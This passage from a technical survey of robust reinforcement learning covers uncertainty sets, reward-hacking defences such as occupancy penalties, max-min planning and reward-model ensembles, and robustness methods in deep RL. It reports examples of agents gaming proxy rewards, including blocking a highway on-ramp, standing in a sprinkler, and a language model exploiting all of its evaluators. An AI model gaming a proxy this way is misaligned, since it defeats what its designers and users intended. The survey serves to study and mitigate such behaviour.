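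The method also did better than PPO under the original reward. Robustness to a changed reward cannot explain that, so the penalty probably helped learning in some other way, for instance by encouraging exploration. Some of the advantage under altered rewards may have the same cause.

### When the agent can see its rewards

The proof that memory never helps assumes that the agent sees states and actions, but not rewards. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With $\gamma=0.9$, choosing by coin toss at every step guarantees an expected total discounted reward of 5, and no policy that ignores the rewards can guarantee more. If the agent can see its rewards, it can guarantee 9.5 by tossing the coin once and then always taking the action that gives 1.

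As with uncertain dynamics, this advantage disappears in the worst case if the set is convex. If the set also contains every average of the two reward functions, it includes one in which both actions give a reward of 1/2, and every policy then has a return of 5.

Whether the agent can observe its true reward depends on the application. A shop can measure its revenue, but an agent trained on a proxy reward observes only the proxy, and increasing the proxy does not necessarily achieve more of what the designer wanted. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore builds a coupled uncertainty set from the assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards.

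### When both are uncertain

Coupled rewards were tractable because the set of occupancy measures was fixed, but if the dynamics are also uncertain, that set changes with the transition model. Dynamic programming still works if the joint set of rewards and transition models is closed, bounded, convex and s-rectangular, and rewards do not depend on the next state.

Derman and colleagues give a formula for a simple case, in which each state has one ball of reward errors with radius $\alpha^r_s$ and another of transition errors with radius $\alpha^P_s$. The penalty in state $s$ is

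$$\|\pi_s\|_2\,\big(\alpha^r_s+\gamma\,\alpha^P_s\,\|v\|_2\big),$$

where $v$ lists the values of all the states. Errors in the dynamics cost more when the future is worth more, so this penalty depends on the values as well as the policy. Derman and colleagues call the method "twice regularised" for this reason.

The formula saves a lot of computation. On a 5-by-5 grid with separate errors for each state-action pair, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for a method that solved a minimisation problem at every update. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds instead of about 100. The gap would probably be smaller against a specialised method, such as the sorting procedure for total-variation balls. An extended version of the paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), adds a learning algorithm that needs no nominal model. For sa-rectangular sets,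 the algorithm converges to the robust values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The formula is more cautious than it needs to be, because it allows any transition errors within the radius, including ones that make a row's probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose there are 25 states, all with value 10, and the agent never randomises. Every next state is equally good, so no real error in the dynamics can matter. But with $\gamma=0.9$ and a transition radius of 0.02, the formula still subtracts 0.9 at every step. The convergence proof also requires the radius to be no larger than the smallest nominal transition probability in the state, so it allows no transition uncertainty in a state where some next state is impossible, as in most grids.

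More general joint sets are hard for two reasons. One is that rewards may depend on the next state. Suppose that under one model the agent never reaches state B and would earn nothing there, while under another it always reaches B and earns 1. Averaging the two models gives a probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2, so the expected reward is 1/4, while the average of the two models' expected rewards is 1/2. A convex set of models can therefore produce a non-convex set of expected rewards and transition probabilities.

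Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a single policy can then be NP-hard, even if the set is s-rectangular, only one state is uncertain and the problem ends after one step. The proof, which ChatGPT also found, again uses the clique problem. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over a group of people, and the agent lands on one person drawn from it. The reward is minus the total probability of the people that person knows, so the expected reward is minus the chance that two people drawn independently know each other. Its lowest value is $-1+1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique.

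The other source of difficulty is coupling between rewards, even when they do not depend on the next state. Kitamura and colleagues combine a finite list of cost functions with a finite sa-rectangular set of transition models. Either part would be easy alone, because a linear programme handles the costs if the dynamics are known, and dynamic programming handles the dynamics if the costs are known. With both, finding a near-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard. For $\gamma=0.9$ and per-step costs between 0 and 1, this holds for any allowed error below 0.37.

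Evaluating a given policy is still easy, because the planner can run dynamic programming once for each cost function. But the worst transitions may differ between cost functions, so the planner can't choose actions using a single list of state values. The same difficulty arises when an agent must keep each of several costs below its limit under uncertain dynamics. Kitamura and colleagues show that even deciding whether a stationary policy can meet all the limits is NP-hard.

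A planner can still get a valid guarantee by replacing the list of rewards with its s-rectangular extension and using dynamic programming. In the delivery example, the adversary could then reward speed at one state and careful handling at the next, so the robot would be guarding against a mix of preferences that no customer has.

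## Can worst-case planning over rewards prevent reward hacking?

To plan for the worst case with a proxy reward, the planner has to specify how the true reward may differ from the proxy. Limiting the error at each state-action pair seldom works, because a proxy can be nearly right in ordinary situations and very wrong in unusual ones. Maximising the proxy can then lead the agent to those unusual situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead judge a proxy by how well it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy visits.

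### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

The reference policy could be typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the state-action pairs this policy visits, with each pair weighted by its occupancy. Reward hacking means optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the reference policy. In this section, $r$ means this correlation and $R$ means a reward function. Occupancies are again scaled to add up to 1, and returns are scaled to match.

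One test environment is a simulated highway where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block an on-ramp, which keeps the highway flowing freely while the cars on the ramp stay stuck. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem doesn't show up in the correlation measured under human driving.

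The definition excludes proxies that were poor from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount at state-action pairs the reference policy never visits.

### Penalising unfamiliar visits

Laidlaw and colleagues prevent hacking by keeping the agent's occupancy measure $\mu$ close to the reference policy's, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. They measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence:

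$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is 0 when the two measures agree and grows quickly when the agent often visits pairs that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose the agent spends half its time blocking ramps. If human drivers do so 1% of the time, $\chi^2$ is 24, and if they do so 0.1% of the time, it is 249. Between the same two cases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice for language models, rises only from 1.6 to 2.8.

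Let $g$ be the agent's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true return, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

$$\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

provided that the agent visits only pairs the reference policy also visits. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the expression in brackets. It estimates the ratio $\mu/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ by training a neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the agent's visits from the reference policy's.

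A penalty on action probabilities, the standard approach for language models, can stay small while the agent's behaviour becomes much more dangerous, because small changes add up over many steps. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is either safe or dangerous, and when it is dangerous it has a 1% chance of returning to the safe range at each step. When it is safe, the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of taking an action that makes it dangerous, and the agent has a 1% chance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities in the safe range is only 0.014, but the patient's time in danger rises from 9% to 50%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee the true return in general.

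The five test environments include a pandemic simulator, in which the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy reward leaves out political costs. In the insulin simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy favours cheap treatment. In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but gets a proxy bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. In the language model experiment, a small reward model is the proxy and a large one serves as the true reward. The table gives the median true return over five runs.

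| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
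| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every environment. The occupancy penalty prevented this and achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic task. For these results, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method by checking the true return, which a designer who lacks the true reward can't do.

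### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO still optimises a single proxy minus a penalty. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng instead use the correlation to define an uncertainty set and plan for the worst reward in it. Let $R_p$ be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The set contains every reward function that also has mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy and whose correlation with $R_p$ is $r$. Choosing another mean or variance would shift or rescale every worst-case return without changing which policy is best.

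The set is coupled because it constrains the mean, variance and correlation, which are calculated over all the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. Suppose the policy visits 100 pairs equally often, $R_p$ is 1 at half of them and −1 at the others, and $r=0.6$. The true reward at any one pair could be 7.9 below the value the proxy predicts, but it can't be that low at every pair, since the variance must stay at 1. The sa-rectangular extension allows an error this large at every pair at once. Even the reference policy would then have a worst-case return of −7.9, although its return is 0 under every reward in the original set.

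Because returns are linear in the reward, the worst case has an exact formula. Write $L=\mu/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the visit ratio, so that the agent's return is the average of $L\cdot R$ under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, but the formula also follows from splitting $R$ and $L$ into parts:

1. Every reward in the set has the form $R=rR_p+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,N$, where $N$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy.
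2. The visit ratio splits in the same way, as $L=1+gR_p+L'$. The remainder $L'$ has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with the proxy.
3. The variance of $L$ is $\chi^2$. The term $gR_p$ accounts for $g^2$ of it, so $L'$ has variance $\chi^2-g^2$.
4. The return is therefore $rg$ plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the average of $L'N$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The adversary reaches this value by making $N$ proportional to $-L'$.

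The agent therefore maximises

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The first term is the part of the proxy gain that the correlation supports. In the second term, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ measures how much of the true reward the proxy doesn't capture, and $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$ measures how far the agent has changed its visits in ways the proxy gain doesn't explain. The adversary puts low rewards where those unexplained extra visits are.

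For example, let $r=0.6$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.8$. A bold policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 8 has a worst case of $0.6\times2-0.8\times\sqrt{8-4}=-0.4$. A cautious policy with a gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.25 has a worst case of $0.6\times1-0.8\times\sqrt{1.25-1}=0.2$. The cautious policy therefore beats the reference policy under every reward in the set, while the bold policy does worse than the reference under at least one, despite having twice the proxy gain.

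The reference policy always scores 0, so an agent that solves the max-min problem exactly scores at least 0 and cannot hack any proxy whose true reward lies in the set.

A policy with a positive proxy gain has a positive worst case exactly when

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}>\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The left side is the correlation between the visit ratio and the proxy. The threshold is 0.8, so the bold policy fails with a correlation of 0.71 and the cautious one passes with 0.89. With $r=0.3$, the threshold rises to 0.95, so when the proxy is weak, a policy passes only if its visit ratio correlates almost perfectly with the proxy. A policy that fails the test still fails when mixed with the reference policy. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between the bold policy and the reference policy, its worst case is still negative, at −0.2.

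Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is positive under exactly the same condition. The two methods therefore classify the same policies as safe, but they can rank them differently. With $r=0.6$, ORPO ranks a policy with a gain of 3 and a divergence of 11.56 above one with a gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, even though the first policy's true worst case is lower (0.52 versus 0.60).

### How the max-min agents performed

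Liu and colleagues used the same five environments to compare their max-min agent with ORPO and with a version of ORPO whose discriminator trained for longer. The table gives scores in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, which scores 0. The worst cases exclude state-action pairs that the reference policy appears never to visit.

| Environment and assumed $r$ | True return: ORPO | True return: ORPO, longer training | True return: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO, longer training | Worst case: max-min |
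|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.3 | 16.91 | 10.26 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic, 0.7 | −1.04 | 1.18 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Insulin, 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes, 0.4 | 6.28 | 4.00 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model, 0.4 | 8.30 | not tested | 5.38 | −1.84 | not tested | −0.10 |

The max-min agent had the best worst case in every environment except the tomato gridworld, but ORPO had a higher true return in three of the five environments.

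However, every worst case in the table is below 0. An exact solution would have a worst case of at least 0, because the agent could always copy the reference policy. The trained agents are much less exposed to bad rewards than ORPO's, but they lack the theoretical guarantee. The gap arises because training has to estimate the visit ratio and improve a neural-network policy by trial and error.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation, $r$. Liu and colleagues trained agents with nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the true reward, the max-min agent beat the reference policy at only two values in the traffic task, three in each of the pandemic and insulin tasks, and five in the tomato task. At all the other values it did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The table includes only values of $r$ at which the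 agent beat the reference policy.

In a second method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that cannot be negative. In the traffic task, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This links the rewards more tightly, since changing one weight changes the reward wherever that feature appears. The adversary picks weights instead of a whole reward function, and a numerical solver finds the worst ones.

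Within this smaller set, the linear agent's worst case was 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, so it beat the reference policy under every reward considered. The worst cases were −0.06 and −1.11 for the general max-min agent, and −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. The linear agent also had higher true returns than the general one, 16.46 versus 12.70 in traffic and 3.65 versus 1.25 in the pandemic.

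The linear agent's protection depends on having the right features. When the adversary could use the true reward's features, including some missing from the proxy, the agent's worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Against the full correlation set in the traffic task, its worst case was −11,900, compared with −268 for the general agent.

The weights in the worst-case reward can also help a designer repair the proxy. In the pandemic task, the worst-case reward for ORPO had a weight of 0.95 on political cost, which the proxy had left out.

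### What the guarantee assumes

The planner has to choose $r$ without knowing the true reward. For a policy that gains on the proxy, the worst case rises with $r$, so guessing too low is safe but guessing too high is not. The cautious policy has a worst case of 0.2 if $r=0.6$ and 0.5 if $r=0.8$, but −0.06 if $r$ is really 0.4. If experts can judge the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, the planner can compute a confidence interval for $r$ and use its lower end. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising the worst regret over the possible values of $r$, but have not tested this.

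Samples of the reference policy's behaviour give no information about state-action pairs that the policy never visits. The correlation places no limit on the reward there, so the adversary can make the worst case arbitrarily low if the agent visits such a pair even once. The agent may do familiar things more often, but it gets no guarantee for anything new, even if the new behaviour is much better.

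In the tomato test, which agent has the better worst case depends on how these pairs are treated. ORPO with longer training spent about 0.003% of its time at unvisited pairs, and the max-min agent spent 0.001%. Liu and colleagues count the smaller share as an advantage for the max-min agent. But its worst case elsewhere was lower, −1.37 against −1.09, so it has the better overall worst case only if the reward at an unvisited pair can fall below about −13,500 standard deviations. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator found no unvisited pairs for any agent, which Liu and colleagues suspect may be because it missed rare events.

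### Two ways to use several reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action. One answer has no effect on the next prompt, so a penalty on occupancy is the same as a penalty on answer probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when a model has long conversations or uses tools.

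Developers can train an ensemble of reward models and treat it as a list of possible rewards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a worst-case rule that gives each answer the lowest score from any member. Another option is to average each member's scores over all prompts and then take the lowest average.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a language model gives one answer to each. One reward model scores the answers 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. Taking the minimum score for each answer and then averaging gives 0, while averaging each reward model's scores and then taking the minimum gives 0.5. The first method is the same as planning with the sa-rectangular extension, which includes a reward function that gives both answers 0, although neither reward model does.

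The two rules can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a bland answer to either prompt would score 0.3 with both reward models. Taking the minimum for each answer favours the bland answer on both prompts, but taking the minimum of the averages favours the original answers because, whichever reward model is right, one of them earns 1.

If the true reward is one of the two models, choosing the bland answers is needlessly cautious. But each model might overrate one answer, so that both answers are really worth 0. Then the guarantee of 0.5 is false, but the guarantee of 0 still holds. The minimum for each answer is safe as long as at least one member, possibly a different one for each answer, does not overrate it. The minimum of the averages is safe only if a single member does not overrate the language model's answers on average. Reward models that make scattered mistakes are more likely to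 meet the first condition, which is a good reason to use the rectangular rule here. The rule is also simpler to run, because the training algorithm can score each answer separately.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also uses the rectangular form. It trains several language models directly on human comparisons, computes the reward implied by each, and takes the lowest reward for each prompt-answer pair. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses the coupled form. Its adversary is a single reward model trained to be more pessimistic about the current policy's answers. All the model's scores depend on the same parameters, so it cannot lower each one independently.

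### Penalties for uncertain answers

The lowest score in an ensemble can be too pessimistic, so several methods use a milder penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers the common choices. For an answer with scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the pessimistic score is

$$-\beta\,\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

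The adversary may give more weight to low-scoring members, but it incurs a penalty that grows with $\beta$. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to 0 gives the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus $\text{variance}/(2\beta)$, which is another of Coste and colleagues' rules. The adversary reweights the ensemble separately for each answer, so every version is rectangular.

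Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0, for a mean of 0.8. The pessimistic score is 0.70 with $\beta=1$ and 0.16 with $\beta=0.1$. The variance rule gives a similar score of 0.71 at $\beta=1$, but at $\beta=0.1$ it gives −0.09, which is lower than any member's score. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues present no experiments, so their paper does not show which rule works best in training.

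Other 2026 methods reduce the influence of uncertain scores instead of computing a worst case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common training algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In its example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average of the four answers to 9. Training then discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the long one.

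Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and training gives less weight to answers with wide ranges. On three datasets of human preferences, they report less reward hacking and better answers than with the standard algorithm. They also prove that the ranges contain the true score with a chosen probability, assuming that new answers resemble those used to calibrate the ranges. Reinforcement learning changes the answers, so this assumption is least reliable when hacking is most likely.

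*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts the reward at each state-action pair separately when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when human ratings vary. Singha proves that the Bellman operator remains a contraction under this discount. In gridworlds and simulated walking tasks, the method reduced hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine other algorithms. However, the human ratings came from three simulated annotators, and the theory assumes that the proxy reward is badly wrong only where the ensemble or the annotators are uncertain.

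### Errors that every reward model shares

That assumption fails if all the reward models make the same mistake. Suppose every model gives a long, empty answer a score of 1, but its true reward is 0. The mean, the minimum and the minimum of the averages are all 1, and the variance is 0. The true reward lies outside both the uncertainty set and its rectangular extension, so choosing one structure over the other can't help.

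Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. If all the models overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same ones accurate models would give if long answers really were better. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models, and averaging already reduces those. A penalty on disagreement can therefore punish fairly harmless errors while missing the shared ones.

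Adding more reward models helps less than it seems to. If $J$ models have errors of equal variance and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

models with independent errors. With $\rho=0.5$, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

Searching for high scores increases the remaining error. Suppose each model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a system generates many answers and keeps the one the five models rate highest. Afrin and Shihab's bound on the expected overestimate of the chosen answer's reward is then 2.4 for 100 answers and 3.3 for 10,000, apart from any constant offset.

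In 2023 experiments, Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced it without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before the final stage of training, but all members still shared some errors.

Their results also show that the choice of rule can matter little. In a test of helpfulness with the smallest reward models, they halved the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, from 0.05 to 0.025. The final score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 when they used the mean of the ensemble, and still fell from 1.59 to 0.24 when they subtracted the standard deviation from the mean.

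*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the benefit by proving how quickly the average of several separately trained reward models improves. Averaging more of them removes only the errors that vary between training runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the judgements of several evaluators improved at first on grade-school mathematics problems. With further training, the evaluators' combined score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, just as it had with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found strategies that exploited all of the evaluators.

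Occupancy penalties can protect against some shared errors because they do not rely on disagreement among reward models. If every reward model overrates a strange kind of answer, the penalty still discourages it as long as the reference policy rarely gives such answers. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches, using a large reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 15.97. Optimizing the average of five small reward models raised this to 16.12, while the max-min method reached 16.32 and ORPO reached 16.51 with a single small reward model. Developers could combine the approaches by using the ensemble's average as the proxy.

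Either way, someone has to check the proxy against information from outside the ensemble. The max-min method needs an estimate of $r$, which requires true rewards for at least some answers. A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for these, because, as Afrin and Shihab show, measuring every reward model against the same judge makes the judge's mistakes look like an error that all the models share. They propose using two outside checks whose mistakes are independent, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate judge. Comparing the errors that each check measures cancels the checks' mistakes and leaves the errors that the reward models really share.

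## Which structure do deep reinforcement learning methods assume when the dynamics are wrong?

Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy with a neural network and usually trains it in a simulator, whose friction, masses and motors never quite match the real ones. Each training method that deals with this mismatch varies the simulator in its own way, which amounts to choosing an uncertainty set, though most of these methods don't define one explicitly.

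In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) write the simulator's transition model as $P_\psi$, where $\psi$ lists physical parameters such as a pendulum's mass and rod length. A single $\psi$ fixes the transition probabilities in every state, so the set of all models $P_\psi$ is generally coupled across states. Whether the agent can benefit from this coupling depends on how often $\psi$ changes.

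### Parameters drawn once per episode

Domain randomisation, which became popular around 2017, works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws $\psi$ from a distribution that the designer has chosen.
2. The agent acts under that $\psi$ until the episode ends.
3. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy to raise its average return over many episodes.

Designers now randomise motor strength, delays, sensor bias and outside disturbances as well as masses and friction, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

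Drawing the simulator's parameters once per episode matches an error that is fixed but unknown, such as a wrong friction constant, but not friction that changes halfway through an episode. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes the simulator as a decision process with hidden parameters, for which the best policy may use the whole history.

Domain randomisation also optimises an average, so it doesn't guarantee a good worst case. Suppose a robot scores 10 with a fast gait on a dry floor and 0 on an oily one, while a careful gait scores 7 on both. If 5% of the simulated floors are oily, the fast gait averages 9.5 and training favours it, although its worst case is 0. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) counts averaging as an advantage, because it can make a controller less conservative than worst-case design does.

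Averaging can still produce caution if the designer randomises too widely. If 40% of the simulated floors are oily, the fast gait averages only 6, so a robot that can't tell the floors apart walks carefully everywhere and gives up 3 on every dry floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the real system first, then randomising only what remains uncertain, while respecting the links between parameters. A simulator that draws mass and inertia independently will sometimes produce a heavy robot that is implausibly easy to turn.

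A worst-case version of the same structure uses the single $\psi$ under which the policy performs worst over the whole run. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* searches for this $\psi$ before each policy update. Its convergence proof needs extra conditions on both the search for $\psi$ and the search for a policy, because gradient methods can fail on coupled sets in general.

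### An adversary that pushes at every step

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and others introduced in 2017, trains a second neural network to disturb the first:

1. At each step, the adversary sees the state and applies a force to the robot, up to a fixed limit.
2. The agent picks its own action in the same state, and the simulator applies both.
3. The agent learns to raise the return and the adversary learns to lower it. They take turns, with one network held fixed while the other learns.

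The force in one state doesn't restrict the force in another, so the implied uncertainty set is s-rectangular. In practice the adversary is slightly more constrained, because one network with shared weights produces the forces for every state.

This structure suits gusts of wind, which can reverse at any moment. The set also includes steady wind, but the agent then has to prepare for reversals that never come. The set excludes forces above the limit and faults that a force can't reproduce, such as a delayed sensor.

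Zouitine and colleagues point out that the main robust deep learning algorithms let an adversary choose new physical parameters $\psi$ at every step. A pendulum can then be heavy and short at one moment and light and long at the next. Letting an adversary choose again at each step is close to planning with the rectangular extension.

Their alternative lets $\psi$ move at most a distance $L$ in one step. Setting $L=0$ keeps the parameters fixed, while a very large $L$ lets them change freely. If friction can range from 0.4 to 1.0 and $L=0.01$, going from one end to the other takes at least 60 steps, so this limit suits a part that wears out gradually. Dynamic programming works again if the planner adds the current $\psi$ to the state. A real robot usually can't observe $\psi$, so one version of the algorithm gives the policy the previous state and action as clues. Zouitine and colleagues can't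 guarantee that any stationary policy is optimal when the policy has no access to $\psi$.

The adversary may also learn faster than the agent and overwhelm it. Later researchers trained agents against several adversaries at once or penalised large forces. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead has the adversary maximise the ratio of the agent's total cost to the total squared force. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the agent's cost more than quadruples.

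### Errors in the agent's own actions

A third group of methods changes the command that the agent sends to its motors. In two versions from 2019, an adversary's command either replaces the agent's with some probability or is blended into it. Suppose the agent commands 1, the adversary commands −1, and the adversary's probability or weight is 10%. The motor usually receives 1 and occasionally −1 with replacement, but always receives 0.8 with blending.

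Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add a shift $\delta$ of at most $\varepsilon$ to each part of the command. They evaluate a policy $\pi$ with

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q(s',a'+\delta)\Big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return from executing $a$ in $s$ and then facing the worst shift at every later step. The adversary chooses a separate shift in each state, and that shift applies to whichever action the agent draws there. The set is therefore s-rectangular, but much narrower than a set of arbitrary transition errors, because the adversary can only produce effects that some nearby command would have produced.

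It therefore suits a motor with erratic errors. If the motor always pulls slightly to the left, the set is wider than necessary, because an agent with memory could learn the bias and correct it. The set excludes failures that the motors can't reproduce. A cart's motor, for example, can't push directly on the pole as wind does.

Training takes three steps and needs no adversary network:

1. Train one network to estimate the ordinary return and another to estimate $Q$ above.
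2. In each state, use gradient steps to find a shift that makes the second estimate as low as possible.
3. Update the policy to raise a weighted average of the two estimates. If improving one would worsen the other, remove the conflicting part of each gradient.

In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, this method's return with no perturbation was 12,088, compared with 9,745 for TD3, the standard algorithm it builds on. The better of the two 2019 methods had a return of 1,461. Under the strongest attack, the returns were 3,228 for this method, 2,941 for TD3 and 676 for the 2019 method. The 2019 methods did give some protection in a walking task, where their return under a weaker attack was 2,389, compared with 1,938 for TD3 and 4,006 for this method.

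The gain without any perturbation suggests that the new method also improves learning in general, so robustness may explain only part of its lead. Nie and colleagues tested their agents only by altering the agents' actions, so their results don't show how the agents would cope with wind or a heavier load.

### Tests on disturbances absent from training

Lee and Lee compared all three structures on the same tasks. In the first, a cart has to balance a pole, and lower scores are better. They trained each method 20 times with different random seeds, then removed the adversaries and tested the agents with either a constant sideways force on the pole or changed masses. In training, the adversaries applied forces of at most 2.5, while the largest test force was 6. Domain randomisation had trained on a range that included every mass in the test.

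| Training method | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Hardest mass change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses, drawn once per episode | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Adversarial force at every step (RARL) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random force at every step | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Adversary replaces 10% of commands | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Adversary blended into commands at 10% | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
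| Adversarial force with the cost-to-force ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Randomising the masses gave the best result when the masses changed and the worst when a force acted on the pole. RARL did about as well as ordinary training when the force was applied and slightly worse when the masses changed. Results varied a lot between seeds, and none of the differences between the ratio method and the best alternative was statistically significant on this task.

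The second task has two poles, one on top of the other, and an episode ends if they fall. The ratio method did much better than the others under a constant force of 4, which is within the training limit of 5. Its cost was 2.63, and the poles fell in 8% of episodes. The best of the other methods, RARL, had a cost of 5.13, and the poles fell in at least 54% of episodes with every other method in the main comparison. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit, the ratio method's lead in cost shrank to 7.29 against 8.01, and the poles fell in 78% of its episodes.

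Robustness to forces partly carried over to changes in mass. The ratio method had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses, although it had never trained with changed masses. In the ninth, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the agent trained with replaced commands. Training with random pushes prepared the agent for most mass changes better than training with random masses did, the opposite of the result with one pole. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) credits adversarial forces with improving robustness to friction and mass changes, but Lee and Lee's results suggest that this depends on the task.

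In other recent tests, protection also carried over unevenly. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested an agent trained on recorded data. Its performance fell by 42.1% under even mild changes to the robot's body that were absent from that data. It performed better under changes in how the robot could move. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), agents became somewhat more stable in general, but part of their robustness was specific to the kind of action perturbation they had trained on.

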